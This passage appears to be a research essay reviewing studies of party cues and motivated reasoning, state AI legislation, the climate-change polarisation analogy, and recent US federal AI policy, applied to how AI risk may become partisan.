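According to the 2017 paper, this kind of partisan disagreement is rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, or over the health risk of mobile phone radiation. People have a social reason to defend a belief only after it becomes a symbol of group loyalty.

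### Cohen's welfare experiments

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen reported four experiments in which American students judged a proposed welfare programme. For the first, he recruited 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with strong views, and later excluded seven of the 79. Each student read a made-up newspaper report about one of two policies. The generous policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The stringent one paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial insurance and no food stamps. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

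Some reports said that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, while others reversed the figures. The students then rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), and these were the averages.

| Policy and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
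| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals much preferred a harsh policy from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, and conservatives much preferred a generous policy from Republicans to a harsh one from Democrats.

The students could tell the policies apart. In a second experiment, on 54 liberals, those who read nothing about the parties rated the generous policy 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Those who learned which party backed each policy gave the stringent Democratic one 5.00 and the generous Republican one 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as much as the others did. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both policies side by side. They preferred the stringent policy when they read nothing about the parties, and the generous one when they learned that Republicans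 backed it. Those who learned the parties' positions reported reading as carefully as those who did not, and they remembered as many details, so laziness does not explain the result.

The fourth experiment gives the best view of the students' thinking. Cohen had 49 liberals read about a job-training programme for poor people. Support averaged 4.97 among those who read only the description and 3.67 among those who also read that Democrats opposed it. In editorials they believed would reach policymakers, 76% of the first group wrote in favour and 71% of the second group wrote against. The party's position had also changed what the students took the programme to be. When they listed their thoughts, the second group was more likely to picture low-paid, menial work, although both groups had read about the same programme.

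Few of the students thought their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their view, and rated the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. They readily believed that party influenced other people, especially their opponents.

The experiments were small. Cohen chose students with strong political views and described near-unanimous support from one party, which is a stronger cue than most real policies get. Both choices make the effect larger than it would be among ordinary voters reading the news.

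The results also do not prove that the students were protecting an identity. A liberal who trusts Democrats and hears that they oppose a training scheme can reasonably guess that the jobs are poor. An unexpected result in the first experiment fits this reading. When Republicans supported the policy, students rated the generous version 4.94 on average and the stringent version 3.70, whatever their own politics. An endorsement that goes against a party's usual leanings is more informative, because the party is unlikely to have given it out of habit. Cohen suggests this as one possible explanation, along with a general liking for moderates. The corresponding result for Democrats who supported a stringent policy was weaker and may have been due to chance.

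### Knowledge and numerical skill

The 2012 climate study tested whether people disagree about risks only because they lack information. If so, those who knew the most science would disagree least. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions and solved mathematical word problems.

Kahan and his co-authors grouped people by their values instead of their party. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept strong differences of rank and dislike interference in people's choices, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, rated it at 7.4. Scientific knowledge made almost no difference overall. Kahan's research group reported on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that people less concerned about the climate correctly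 answered an average of 12.6 out of 22 science and mathematics questions, while people more concerned answered 12.3.

However, egalitarian communitarians who scored higher on knowledge were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists who scored higher were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people best able to understand the evidence, and this was also true for nuclear power.

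The correlations behind this famous finding are very small. A correlation of −0.12 means scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern within that group. The study also measured everything at one moment, so it does not establish the cause. Knowledge may help people defend their side, as the paper proposes, or people who follow a subject closely may have heard more of their own side's arguments. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican, so the gap of more than four points is not a gap between the parties.

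The 2017 study was an experiment, so it is better evidence about causes. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. Some saw a table about a skin cream and whether patients' rashes got better or worse. Others saw one about whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so half saw a result in favour of the cream or the ban and half saw a result against it.

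The researchers designed the problem to be tricky. Here is a version with invented numbers.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use the cream | 100 | 20 |

The right method is to compare proportions. Only 71% of those who used the cream got better, compared with 83% of those who did not, so the cream seems to have done harm. Most people instead notice that 200 is more than 80, or more than 100, and conclude that the cream works.

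People with strong numerical skills did much better than others on the skin-cream problem. On the handgun problem, answers were less accurate and divided along political lines, with a wider division among the most numerate. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that these people had used their skill selectively, working through the numbers when the obvious answer was unwelcome and accepting that answer when it suited them. They called this motivated numeracy.

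### Bias or different starting beliefs

Other researchers who repeated the motivated numeracy experiment found a weaker effect or none. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The popular claim that clever people are the most biased about politics therefore rests on weak evidence. The separate claim that partisans interpret the same evidence differently has more support, but such differences do not show that partisans are protecting an identity.

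Druckman and McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that two people who both want the truth will react differently to a scientific report on climate change if one trusts the scientists and the other does not. One will accept the report and the other will dismiss it, which is also what identity-protective reasoning would produce. In terms of Bayes' rule, an observer sees the posterior odds but cannot tell whether a low likelihood ratio came from honest distrust of the scientists or from dislike of the conclusion.

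Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a related problem in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Researchers can randomly assign the evidence that people see, but not the party they belong to, and party is correlated with many earlier beliefs. Someone who has long believed that handgun bans reduce crime may suspect a mistake if a quick look at the table suggests that the ban failed, and check the numbers again. She would have no reason to check if the ban seemed to have worked. Her answers would look politically motivated, but a doctor who trusted the skin cream might check just as selectively without any political motive.

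This objection is correct, but partisans may still be biased. Their earlier beliefs may come from a party, and they will keep those beliefs if they check only the results that surprise them. Still, an AI safety researcher trying to reach a sceptical audience needs to know why it is sceptical. An audience that distrusts one source may listen to another, but changing the source probably won't help if the audience has too much to lose by accepting the conclusion.

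Some of the best evidence against the gloomier view comes from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They showed American partisans arguments and evidence on a range of policies, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. The leaders' positions moved opinion, but the arguments persuaded people about as much when their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position. This is how people would behave if they multiplied the likelihood ratio for the leader's cue by the one for the argument, instead of ignoring the argument when their leader disagreed.

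A good argument therefore still influences people whose leader opposes it. They may end up on their leader's side anyway, because the leader influenced them more than the argument did.

### When details outweigh the party

Cohen's students followed their party even though they had all the details of a policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) describes two large, more recent experiments on American adults, which gave some people information about a policy and put others in conditions that demanded more mental effort. The information did weaken the influence of party cues, but effort alone did not.

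The finding about effort agrees with Cohen's, since his students read carefully and still followed their party. The finding about information is harder to reconcile with his. The most likely explanation is that Cohen used committed partisans and a very strong cue, while Tappin and McKay tested a wider public. A weakened cue can also still have some influence. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that the effect varied by issue, and that some people may use information to weigh the policy's merits while others look in it for hints about what people like them are supposed to think. For example, a Republican who reads that an AI law would create a new federal agency learns what the law does, but also that it is the kind of law Republicans usually oppose.

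Information about a policy's consequences may do the most to limit the influence of party loyalty. In an experiment described on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019), Democrats were willing to support either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on which their party backed. They became less willing to follow their party once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was obvious from the start. Similarly, *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research in which cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion, a subject on which most people already know what they think.

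Many proposals about advanced AI are more like the tax question than like abortion. Few voters could say offhand whether licensing AI developers is a left-wing or a right-wing idea, or who would pay for it. This evidence suggests that a party could lead its supporters to either favour or oppose licensing, but less easily once they had learned what licences would do.

How divided people already are affects whom they will listen to. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine similar experiments on international issues, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. In each, Americans read the same expert opinion, attributed to a Republican expert, a Democratic expert or one with no party. On issues where the parties were not far apart and many people did not yet share the experts' view, all three experts moved people towards it, even the one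 from the opposing party. But when the parties were already polarised, people resisted the expert with no party, and party-labelled messages pushed the two sides further apart.

If the same holds for AI, an independent scientist can still persuade supporters of both parties that a model is dangerous, because the two groups rated AI's risk to society almost identically as recently as October 2025. The scientist would probably have less success on whether the government has done enough, because their answers to that question differed by 24 points.

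### Two experiments with chatbots

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people come to see a source, in this case ChatGPT, as partisan. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with the chatbot, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

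Beforehand, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the same thing, plus facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. Republicans in this group read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. All of these facts were true, so a critic could truthfully present Altman as an ally of either party.

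Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group with no warning and by 0.86 in the group with the strongest warning, so the warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning cut it by 23%. The general warning about bias had no clear effect, which suggests that people reacted to the party and not to the idea that a machine might be wrong. Complete reversals of opinion also fell, from 34.4% of people to 22.1%.

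People who read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since someone who merely distrusted the chatbot could have ignored it. I find the evidence mixed. Arguing back may also be a reasonable response to the warning, just as a customer has good reason to ask harder questions after learning that a salesman earns a commission. If people had been defending their identity, the warning should have had a larger effect on strong partisans and on those who most disliked the other party, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no such difference.

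The strongest warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The experiment involved one conversation about economics with one kind of chatbot, so this result may not apply to a human scientist or to claims about the dangers of AI.

In the second experiment, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot in September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a party and, separately, a position, so some people talked to a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with them on the issue, and others to one that supported their own party but disagreed.

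Participants began with an average gap of 47.5 points between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party ended up with a gap 5.29 points smaller, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party ended up with a gap 3.12 points smaller, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party also thought the two parties were closer together on the issue, by almost 10 points out of 100.

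Nobody's own position on the issue changed much in any group, so it is possible to weaken the link people make between a party and an opinion without persuading them to change their own. That link lets voters reject a proposal on hearing who supports it, and weakening it might help people judge an argument about AI more fairly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* did not test whether it would, and almost all the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, some of the difference could have come from agreeable conversations with an ally making people more partisan. People also enjoyed the unexpected conversations less, so it would be hard to get anyone to have them regularly.

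### No direct test on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested how a party's endorsement of a claim about the dangers of advanced AI, or of a proposal to regulate it, affects people's opinions, though a recent or little-known one may exist. For now, the effect of party cues on beliefs about AI risk is an inference from studies of welfare, taxes, foreign policy and the climate.

The closest study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), is still under way. It is a randomised trial at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, registered in August 2026 and due to end on 1 November. Participants say what they expect from AI. Some then reflect on an economic group they belong to, others on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. They all divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and rate policies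 on job retraining, inequality, national security and discrimination.

The registry entry, last updated in September, lists no results. Any results will show how thinking about different identities affects people's priorities, not how people respond to a party. The planned sample of 600 to 800 participants is enough to detect a difference between identity groups of about half a standard deviation. That is a large effect for a few minutes of reflection, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

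*How new issues become polarized* observes that legislators first took up AI policy without established partisan cues. People have little reason to defend a belief that nobody yet treats as a sign of party membership. But they follow cues most readily on unfamiliar policies. Supporters of either party might therefore adopt their leaders' view of AI quickly and give it up just as quickly if the leaders changed course or better information came along.

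Researchers could easily run an experiment to test how party loyalty changes judgements about a risk. They could ask people how likely they think a particular harm is, show them all the same test result for an AI model, and randomly vary whether Democrats, Republicans or neither had endorsed a warning based on it. Asking beforehand how much people trust each party on technical questions would help to distinguish those who honestly rely on a source from those who are defending their side.

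## How a new policy question becomes attached to a party

A party cue can move opinion only after a party has taken a position, and before 2023 neither American party had a settled position on AI. State legislatures passed AI laws with votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied that period in *How new issues become polarized* (2026) to find out what makes lawmakers treat a new issue as partisan. They surveyed state legislators and followed five bills from committee to final vote. The bills were modest, on matters such as hiring software and facial recognition. People who want to know how a larger dispute might go often look to climate change instead.

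### Four triggers and subsystem shopping

A proposal can provoke a partisan reaction because of how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders take part, or which policy area it falls under.

Supporters of a law on software that screens job applicants might say that applicants do not know a computer is judging them, or that the software turns away black applicants. Either definition of the problem could lead to the same law, but the second brings in an argument about race that the parties have had for decades. The policy tool is what the government would do, such as making employers tell applicants about the software or creating an agency that can fine employers. Stakeholders are the people and groups who try to influence the law. Legislators of one party may trust a chamber of commerce, while those of the other trust a civil rights group. The law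 also has to belong to a policy area, such as employment or civil rights, where the parties may already hold fixed positions.

Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for a policy area with regular participants, a usual account of what is wrong and preferred remedies. AI at first had no subsystem of its own but touched many others. This allowed what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, the search for a policy area where a proposal will meet the least partisan resistance. For example, supporters of a rule requiring developers to test a model before releasing it could present the rule as consumer protection, national security or technology policy. Each choice would bring in different committees, lobbyists and old disputes.

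Someone shopping for a subsystem can stay in one legislature and change what people think a bill is about. The better-known tactic, venue shopping, means choosing between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

### What state legislators thought

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Among the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% supported managing AI carefully. The table shows the percentage of each party that held each view.

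| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 | 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 | 33 |
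| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |

The parties were close on whether AI carries serious risks in general, but far apart on formal regulation and on police and military uses of AI. Among Democrats, 33% preferred what the researchers call soft governance, in which the government monitors companies and offers incentives without formally regulating them, compared with 53% of Republicans. Another 8% of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

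The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and Democrats ranked international bodies higher. But on AI's ethical and social implications, both parties ranked academic researchers second on average.

The survey is better evidence that the parties disagree about regulation than that they agree about risk. With roughly 42 Democratic and 84 Republican respondents, the margin of error on a difference between the parties would be about 16 to 18 points even if the sample were random. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to be chance, but the true gap on risk could be 20 points, even though the survey found only 6. Legislators who answered an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than the 98% who did not. None of the respondents came from California, where many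 of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

The result on regulation does have outside support, since the survey of county and town officials in spring 2022 found a similar gap.

### Five bills in three states

American states enacted 19 measures on AI between 2019 and 2022, most of which set up studies, built state capacity or encouraged innovation. Six imposed rules. The researchers examined five of these, leaving out Alabama's because they could not get enough records.

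Idaho's 2019 bill concerned pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. The original version required proof that such tools were free of bias. In committee, supporters said the tools allowed racial bias. One representative replied that no such bias existed. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing bail system's financial unfairness was a real problem, while bias in the software was only theoretical.

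The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument. He said his main worry was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly passed committee, and he offered to work on amendments. Lawmakers removed the bias requirement and kept the public's right to inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

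Companies that insure bail helped advance the new argument. They lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk assessment makes such releases easier. The head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting the bill and urged the committee to settle for transparency. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a question about criminal justice into one about how the state uses technology.

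In 2019 Illinois required companies that use AI to review video interviews to notify applicants and get their consent. Both parties supported this, and two of the three witnesses who registered support in one House committee represented the Chamber of Commerce. A 2021 amendment added that employers who relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired. The amendment carried no penalties and one Republican representative spoke for it, but a small block of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

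A 2021 Colorado law required insurers to test whether their use of AI discriminated against protected groups, and to report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

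A year later Colorado took up facial recognition. The new bill paused purchases by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a group to propose permanent ones. Six academics supported it. Only two witnesses testified against it, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Users of the technology disagreed. The association of police chiefs favoured a pause on purchases, while the director of an information-sharing consortium argued that the tools could improve public safety. The bill passed with some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance law.

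| Law | Whose use of AI | Main problem in the debate | What the law required | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019 | Courts | Secrecy, after an argument about bias | Public access to documents | All in favour |
| Illinois 2019 | Employers | Secrecy and privacy | Notice and consent | Broadly in favour |
| Illinois 2021 | Employers | Racial bias | Reports on race and ethnicity | A small block against |
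| Colorado 2021 | Insurers | Discrimination | Testing and reporting | Against |
| Colorado 2022 | Police and schools | Several, including racial bias | Pause on purchases, interim rules | Divided |

Racial bias comes closest to consistently triggering Republican opposition. Republicans voted against the two laws whose debates centred on it, though only a small number opposed one of them. They supported laws about secrecy, and many accepted the facial recognition bill, where race was one problem among several.

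Strictness alone explains less, since the facial recognition law was the toughest of the five but won more Republican votes than the insurance law, which only required companies to test and report. Jacobson and colleagues point to the academic witnesses, divisions among the technology's users, and the decision to cover schools as well as police, which kept the bill from becoming another argument about crime.

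A simpler explanation is that the facial recognition law restrained the government and the insurance law restrained businesses. A Republican who dislikes regulation can limit what the police buy without contradicting himself. Idaho's law also applied to the public sector. Illinois's 2019 law applied to private companies, but business groups did not mind it. Five bills are not enough to show which explanation is right, since the two Colorado bills differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area.

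Subsystem shopping can also weaken a law, as it did in Idaho. The law passed because it no longer included its supporters' original demand, a requirement to show that the software was unbiased. Giving up a requirement for safety tests to win votes for a transparency law would create the same problem, because publishing a model's test results helps only if somebody runs the tests and can act on the results.

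Early agreement may also be shallow. Republicans may accept a weak rule because it gives a technology official approval and prevents a stricter one, while Democrats may vote for it as a first step. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus". During the Illinois debates, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that requiring only notice could help employers justify using AI without preventing discrimination. The parties began to divide when the next bill required more.

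### From hiring software to catastrophic risk

The researchers studied only bills that became law, which excludes bills that one party killed. Those bills might have revealed more about what provokes a party. The researchers argue that the same mechanisms operate in failed bills but are harder to observe, which is plausible but untested.

None of the five bills dealt with catastrophic risk, and the survey had no questions about loss of control or about AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Its closest question, on autonomous weapons, produced the widest partisan gap, which suggests that security issues can divide the parties too. Democratic and Republican legislators may both worry about national security and still disagree about whether a powerful technology makes the country safer.

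If the triggers work the same way for advanced AI, defining the problem as loss of control should make it easier for the parties to cooperate. Jacobson and colleagues found that lawmakers cooperate more readily on a problem that technology creates than on an old dispute that technology makes worse, and neither party has an old position on machines escaping human control. Remedies are harder to agree on, because licences and compulsory tests are formal regulation, and inspectors would need the government expertise that Republican legislators were reluctant to fund. AI developers have also become better organised since Clearview appeared alone in Colorado.

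The researchers think easy cooperation between the parties has been ending since 2022, partly because of changes in federal policy. But the partisan gap among local officials halved after the release of ChatGPT, so a dramatic event can bring the parties closer even on the policy tool that divides them most.

### How climate change divided Americans

Climate change reached the American national agenda in the late 1980s. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes the conflict that followed. By the early 1990s, scientists, environmental groups and sympathetic officials had persuaded policymakers that the problem was real. Conservative foundations and think tanks, some funded by oil and coal companies, then organised against them and promoted a small number of scientists who disputed the mainstream findings. Reporters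 who felt obliged to present both sides gave these scientists more attention than their standing warranted.

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked climate science. In the 2000 presidential campaign, the Democrat Al Gore called for urgent action, and George W. Bush, who won, questioned the evidence. By 2010, Republican candidates had to express scepticism about climate science.

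All four triggers were present for global warming. The problem was a fault in the industrial economy, and the proposed solution was a binding international treaty, which conservatives saw as a threat to growth and national sovereignty. Environmental groups and fossil fuel companies took opposing sides, and environmental policy was already dividing the parties. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar patterns for other environmental problems, so global warming was not a special case. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, likewise tie the split to a wider polarisation of American politics.

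Voters divided more slowly than politicians. McCright and Dunlap used Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults each March from 2001 to 2010 to track the percentage of each party who believed that the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |

Among all adults, the figure hardly changed, from 54% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, so this was a clear case of partisan sorting. The gap between the parties still widened after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, income, education and religious attendance. Until 2007, it widened mostly because Democrats became more convinced. Republican belief then fell by 17 points in three years.

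McCright and Dunlap favour the theory that activists and politicians divide first and voters follow. Their evidence fits this theory, but some of the change could come from people switching party, as is also true of Pew's series on AI.

### Whose signals drove the split

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democrats unintentionally contributed much to Republican scepticism about climate change, which is usually attributed to industry and conservative leaders. They measured climate scepticism using nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track messages from politicians and other sources in the news. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. On this account, Republicans heard Democrats call for action and became more sceptical in response.

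The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that Republicans heard an overwhelming number of climate warnings from politicians whose party and ideology they opposed, while conservative news outlets carried a more mixed message than people usually suppose. If so, many Republicans reacted to Democratic warnings as Ben did to Party A's endorsement, and found the claim less believable.

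It is hard to separate this backlash from the effect of the campaign against climate science using data over time, because Democrats talk most about the climate when they are close to passing a law, which is also when industry and Republicans fight hardest. McCright and Dunlap report that conservative groups and industry lobbyists stepped up their efforts in response to Barack Obama's administration, so signals from both sides grew stronger together. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which they present as further evidence that the cues caused the change. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the sample may not represent the public. Backlash probably contributed to the split, but the people who funded the campaign against climate science may still share responsibility for it.

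Both explanations depend on political leaders, and Tesler's (2017) *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* helps test this. Many American conservatives doubt both global warming and evolution, though scientists agree on both. If the cause were a general distrust of science, following political news should affect both doubts equally. But Tesler found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about the climate and had no influence on their views of evolution. McCright and Dunlap's polls show a related pattern, with a wider partisan gap among people who said they understood global warming very well (79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought it had begun) than among everyone else (62% and 44%).

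### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

Some people in the AI debate think the comparison with climate change proves little. They argue that parties in many countries have continued to broadly agree on climate change, so the American split may be due to American politics rather than to the nature of scientific warnings. They also say that climate policy has been held back less by polarisation than by the practical difficulty of carrying it out.

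A new issue need not divide left from right, and a country whose leaders do not fight over it may avoid the split. Tesler compared countries as well as periods, and found that opinion depends strongly on how prevalent ideological cues are. McCright and Dunlap cite research finding that American newspapers were more likely than newspapers in other developed nations to present climate science as uncertain.

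That is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because so many leading AI developers are American. Other countries can cut their own emissions while the US government is deadlocked, but they have less influence over how a company in San Francisco trains its models. The second part of the reply is weaker, at least for the United States. McCright and Dunlap call the divide between political leaders a serious impediment to effective federal policy on greenhouse gases.

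AI risk most resembles climate change in how voters learn about the danger, since few of them can check an AI system or a climate model. Both issues also involve a wealthy industry with reasons to resist regulation, and remedies that would give the government more power over business. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a prominent Democrat who campaigns on AI risk could make some Republicans less worried, even if her evidence is sound. Democratic politicians are still arguing over a version of this problem. According to Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?*, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse urged his party in January 2026 to ignore calls to stop talking about the climate.

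The two cases differ on several other points. Environmental protection was already a Democratic cause when global warming became a political issue, and Democrats were more convinced of the problem than Republicans throughout the decade that McCright and Dunlap studied. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024, and many voters trust neither party on it. Either party could still claim the issue, so a few years of campaigning could decide which one does.

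The industries have also behaved differently. Oil and coal companies paid people to dispute the evidence of harm, whereas some heads of AI companies have warned about their own products and called for a slowdown. Politicians cannot easily dismiss these warnings as attacks on business, because they come from business leaders. But voters who distrust the companies may suspect that the warnings are meant to promote their products, and a company can warn of danger in general while lobbying against a particular rule.

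Scientists agree less about AI risk than about climate change, which makes AI more vulnerable to a partisan split. Republicans who rejected global warming had to reject the conclusions of national academies and the UN's climate panel, whereas a party that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI can quote respected researchers. More agreement among researchers would not necessarily prevent a split, because the partisan gap on climate widened most after the scientific consensus was well established.

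The AI debate is also moving faster than the climate debate, and events interrupt it more often. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that the climate agenda shifted with news and outside events, for better and for worse. AI incidents may have a stronger effect because they can have an identifiable cause and a date, as the breach of Hugging Face did, while warming is gradual and scientists struggle to attribute any one storm to it. An incident could bring the parties together or lead each to blame someone different.

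Perhaps the most important difference is that Republicans who oppose regulating AI have mostly not denied that it is dangerous. On climate change, people who opposed action also tended not to believe in the problem. In the Massachusetts poll of April 2025, just over half of Republicans agreed that AI will threaten the future of humanity. If AI is following the path of climate change, that share should fall sharply as Democratic leaders talk more about the danger, even if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

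## Party leaders, campaign money and the 2026 midterms

President Joe Biden sent the first strong party signal on AI safety in October 2023, when he signed an executive order on AI. One part, which dealt with catastrophic risk, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with racial discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, all established Democratic causes. A Republican who favoured the safety tests therefore had to explain why she agreed with one part of a Democratic president's order and not the rest.

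In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it held back innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on the technology. The party was telling technology companies that it would regulate them less, and conservative voters that Biden's AI rules belonged with other progressive policies they disliked. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended its reporting rule for the most powerful models.

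### "Woke AI" and the ban on Anthropic

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to neutrality. The order did not concern misuse of AI or loss of control over it. But developers use some of the same training methods to stop a model from insulting people and to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. Conservatives who had come to see training against insults as left-wing censorship therefore had a reason to suspect training against dangerous instructions too.

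But the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called on the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks. Trump had rejected Biden's order, but he kept this aim from it and described it in terms that Republicans found easier to accept.

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump called it a radical-left company. His supporters learned that an AI company known for its concern with safety was on the other side, and other developers saw that they could lose government business by setting their own limits. Not every conservative or libertarian sided with Trump, though. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of most AI regulation, named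 surveillance and autonomous weapons in its analysis of the midterms as subjects on which the two parties might agree on guardrails.

### Republicans against Republicans on state laws

Preemption, a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, has divided Republicans more openly than any other AI policy. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to use Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote makes senators look more united than they were, because the moratorium was certain to fail by then and even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it.

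Trump then tried to limit state AI laws, mostly without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied each time, and argued that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's laws.

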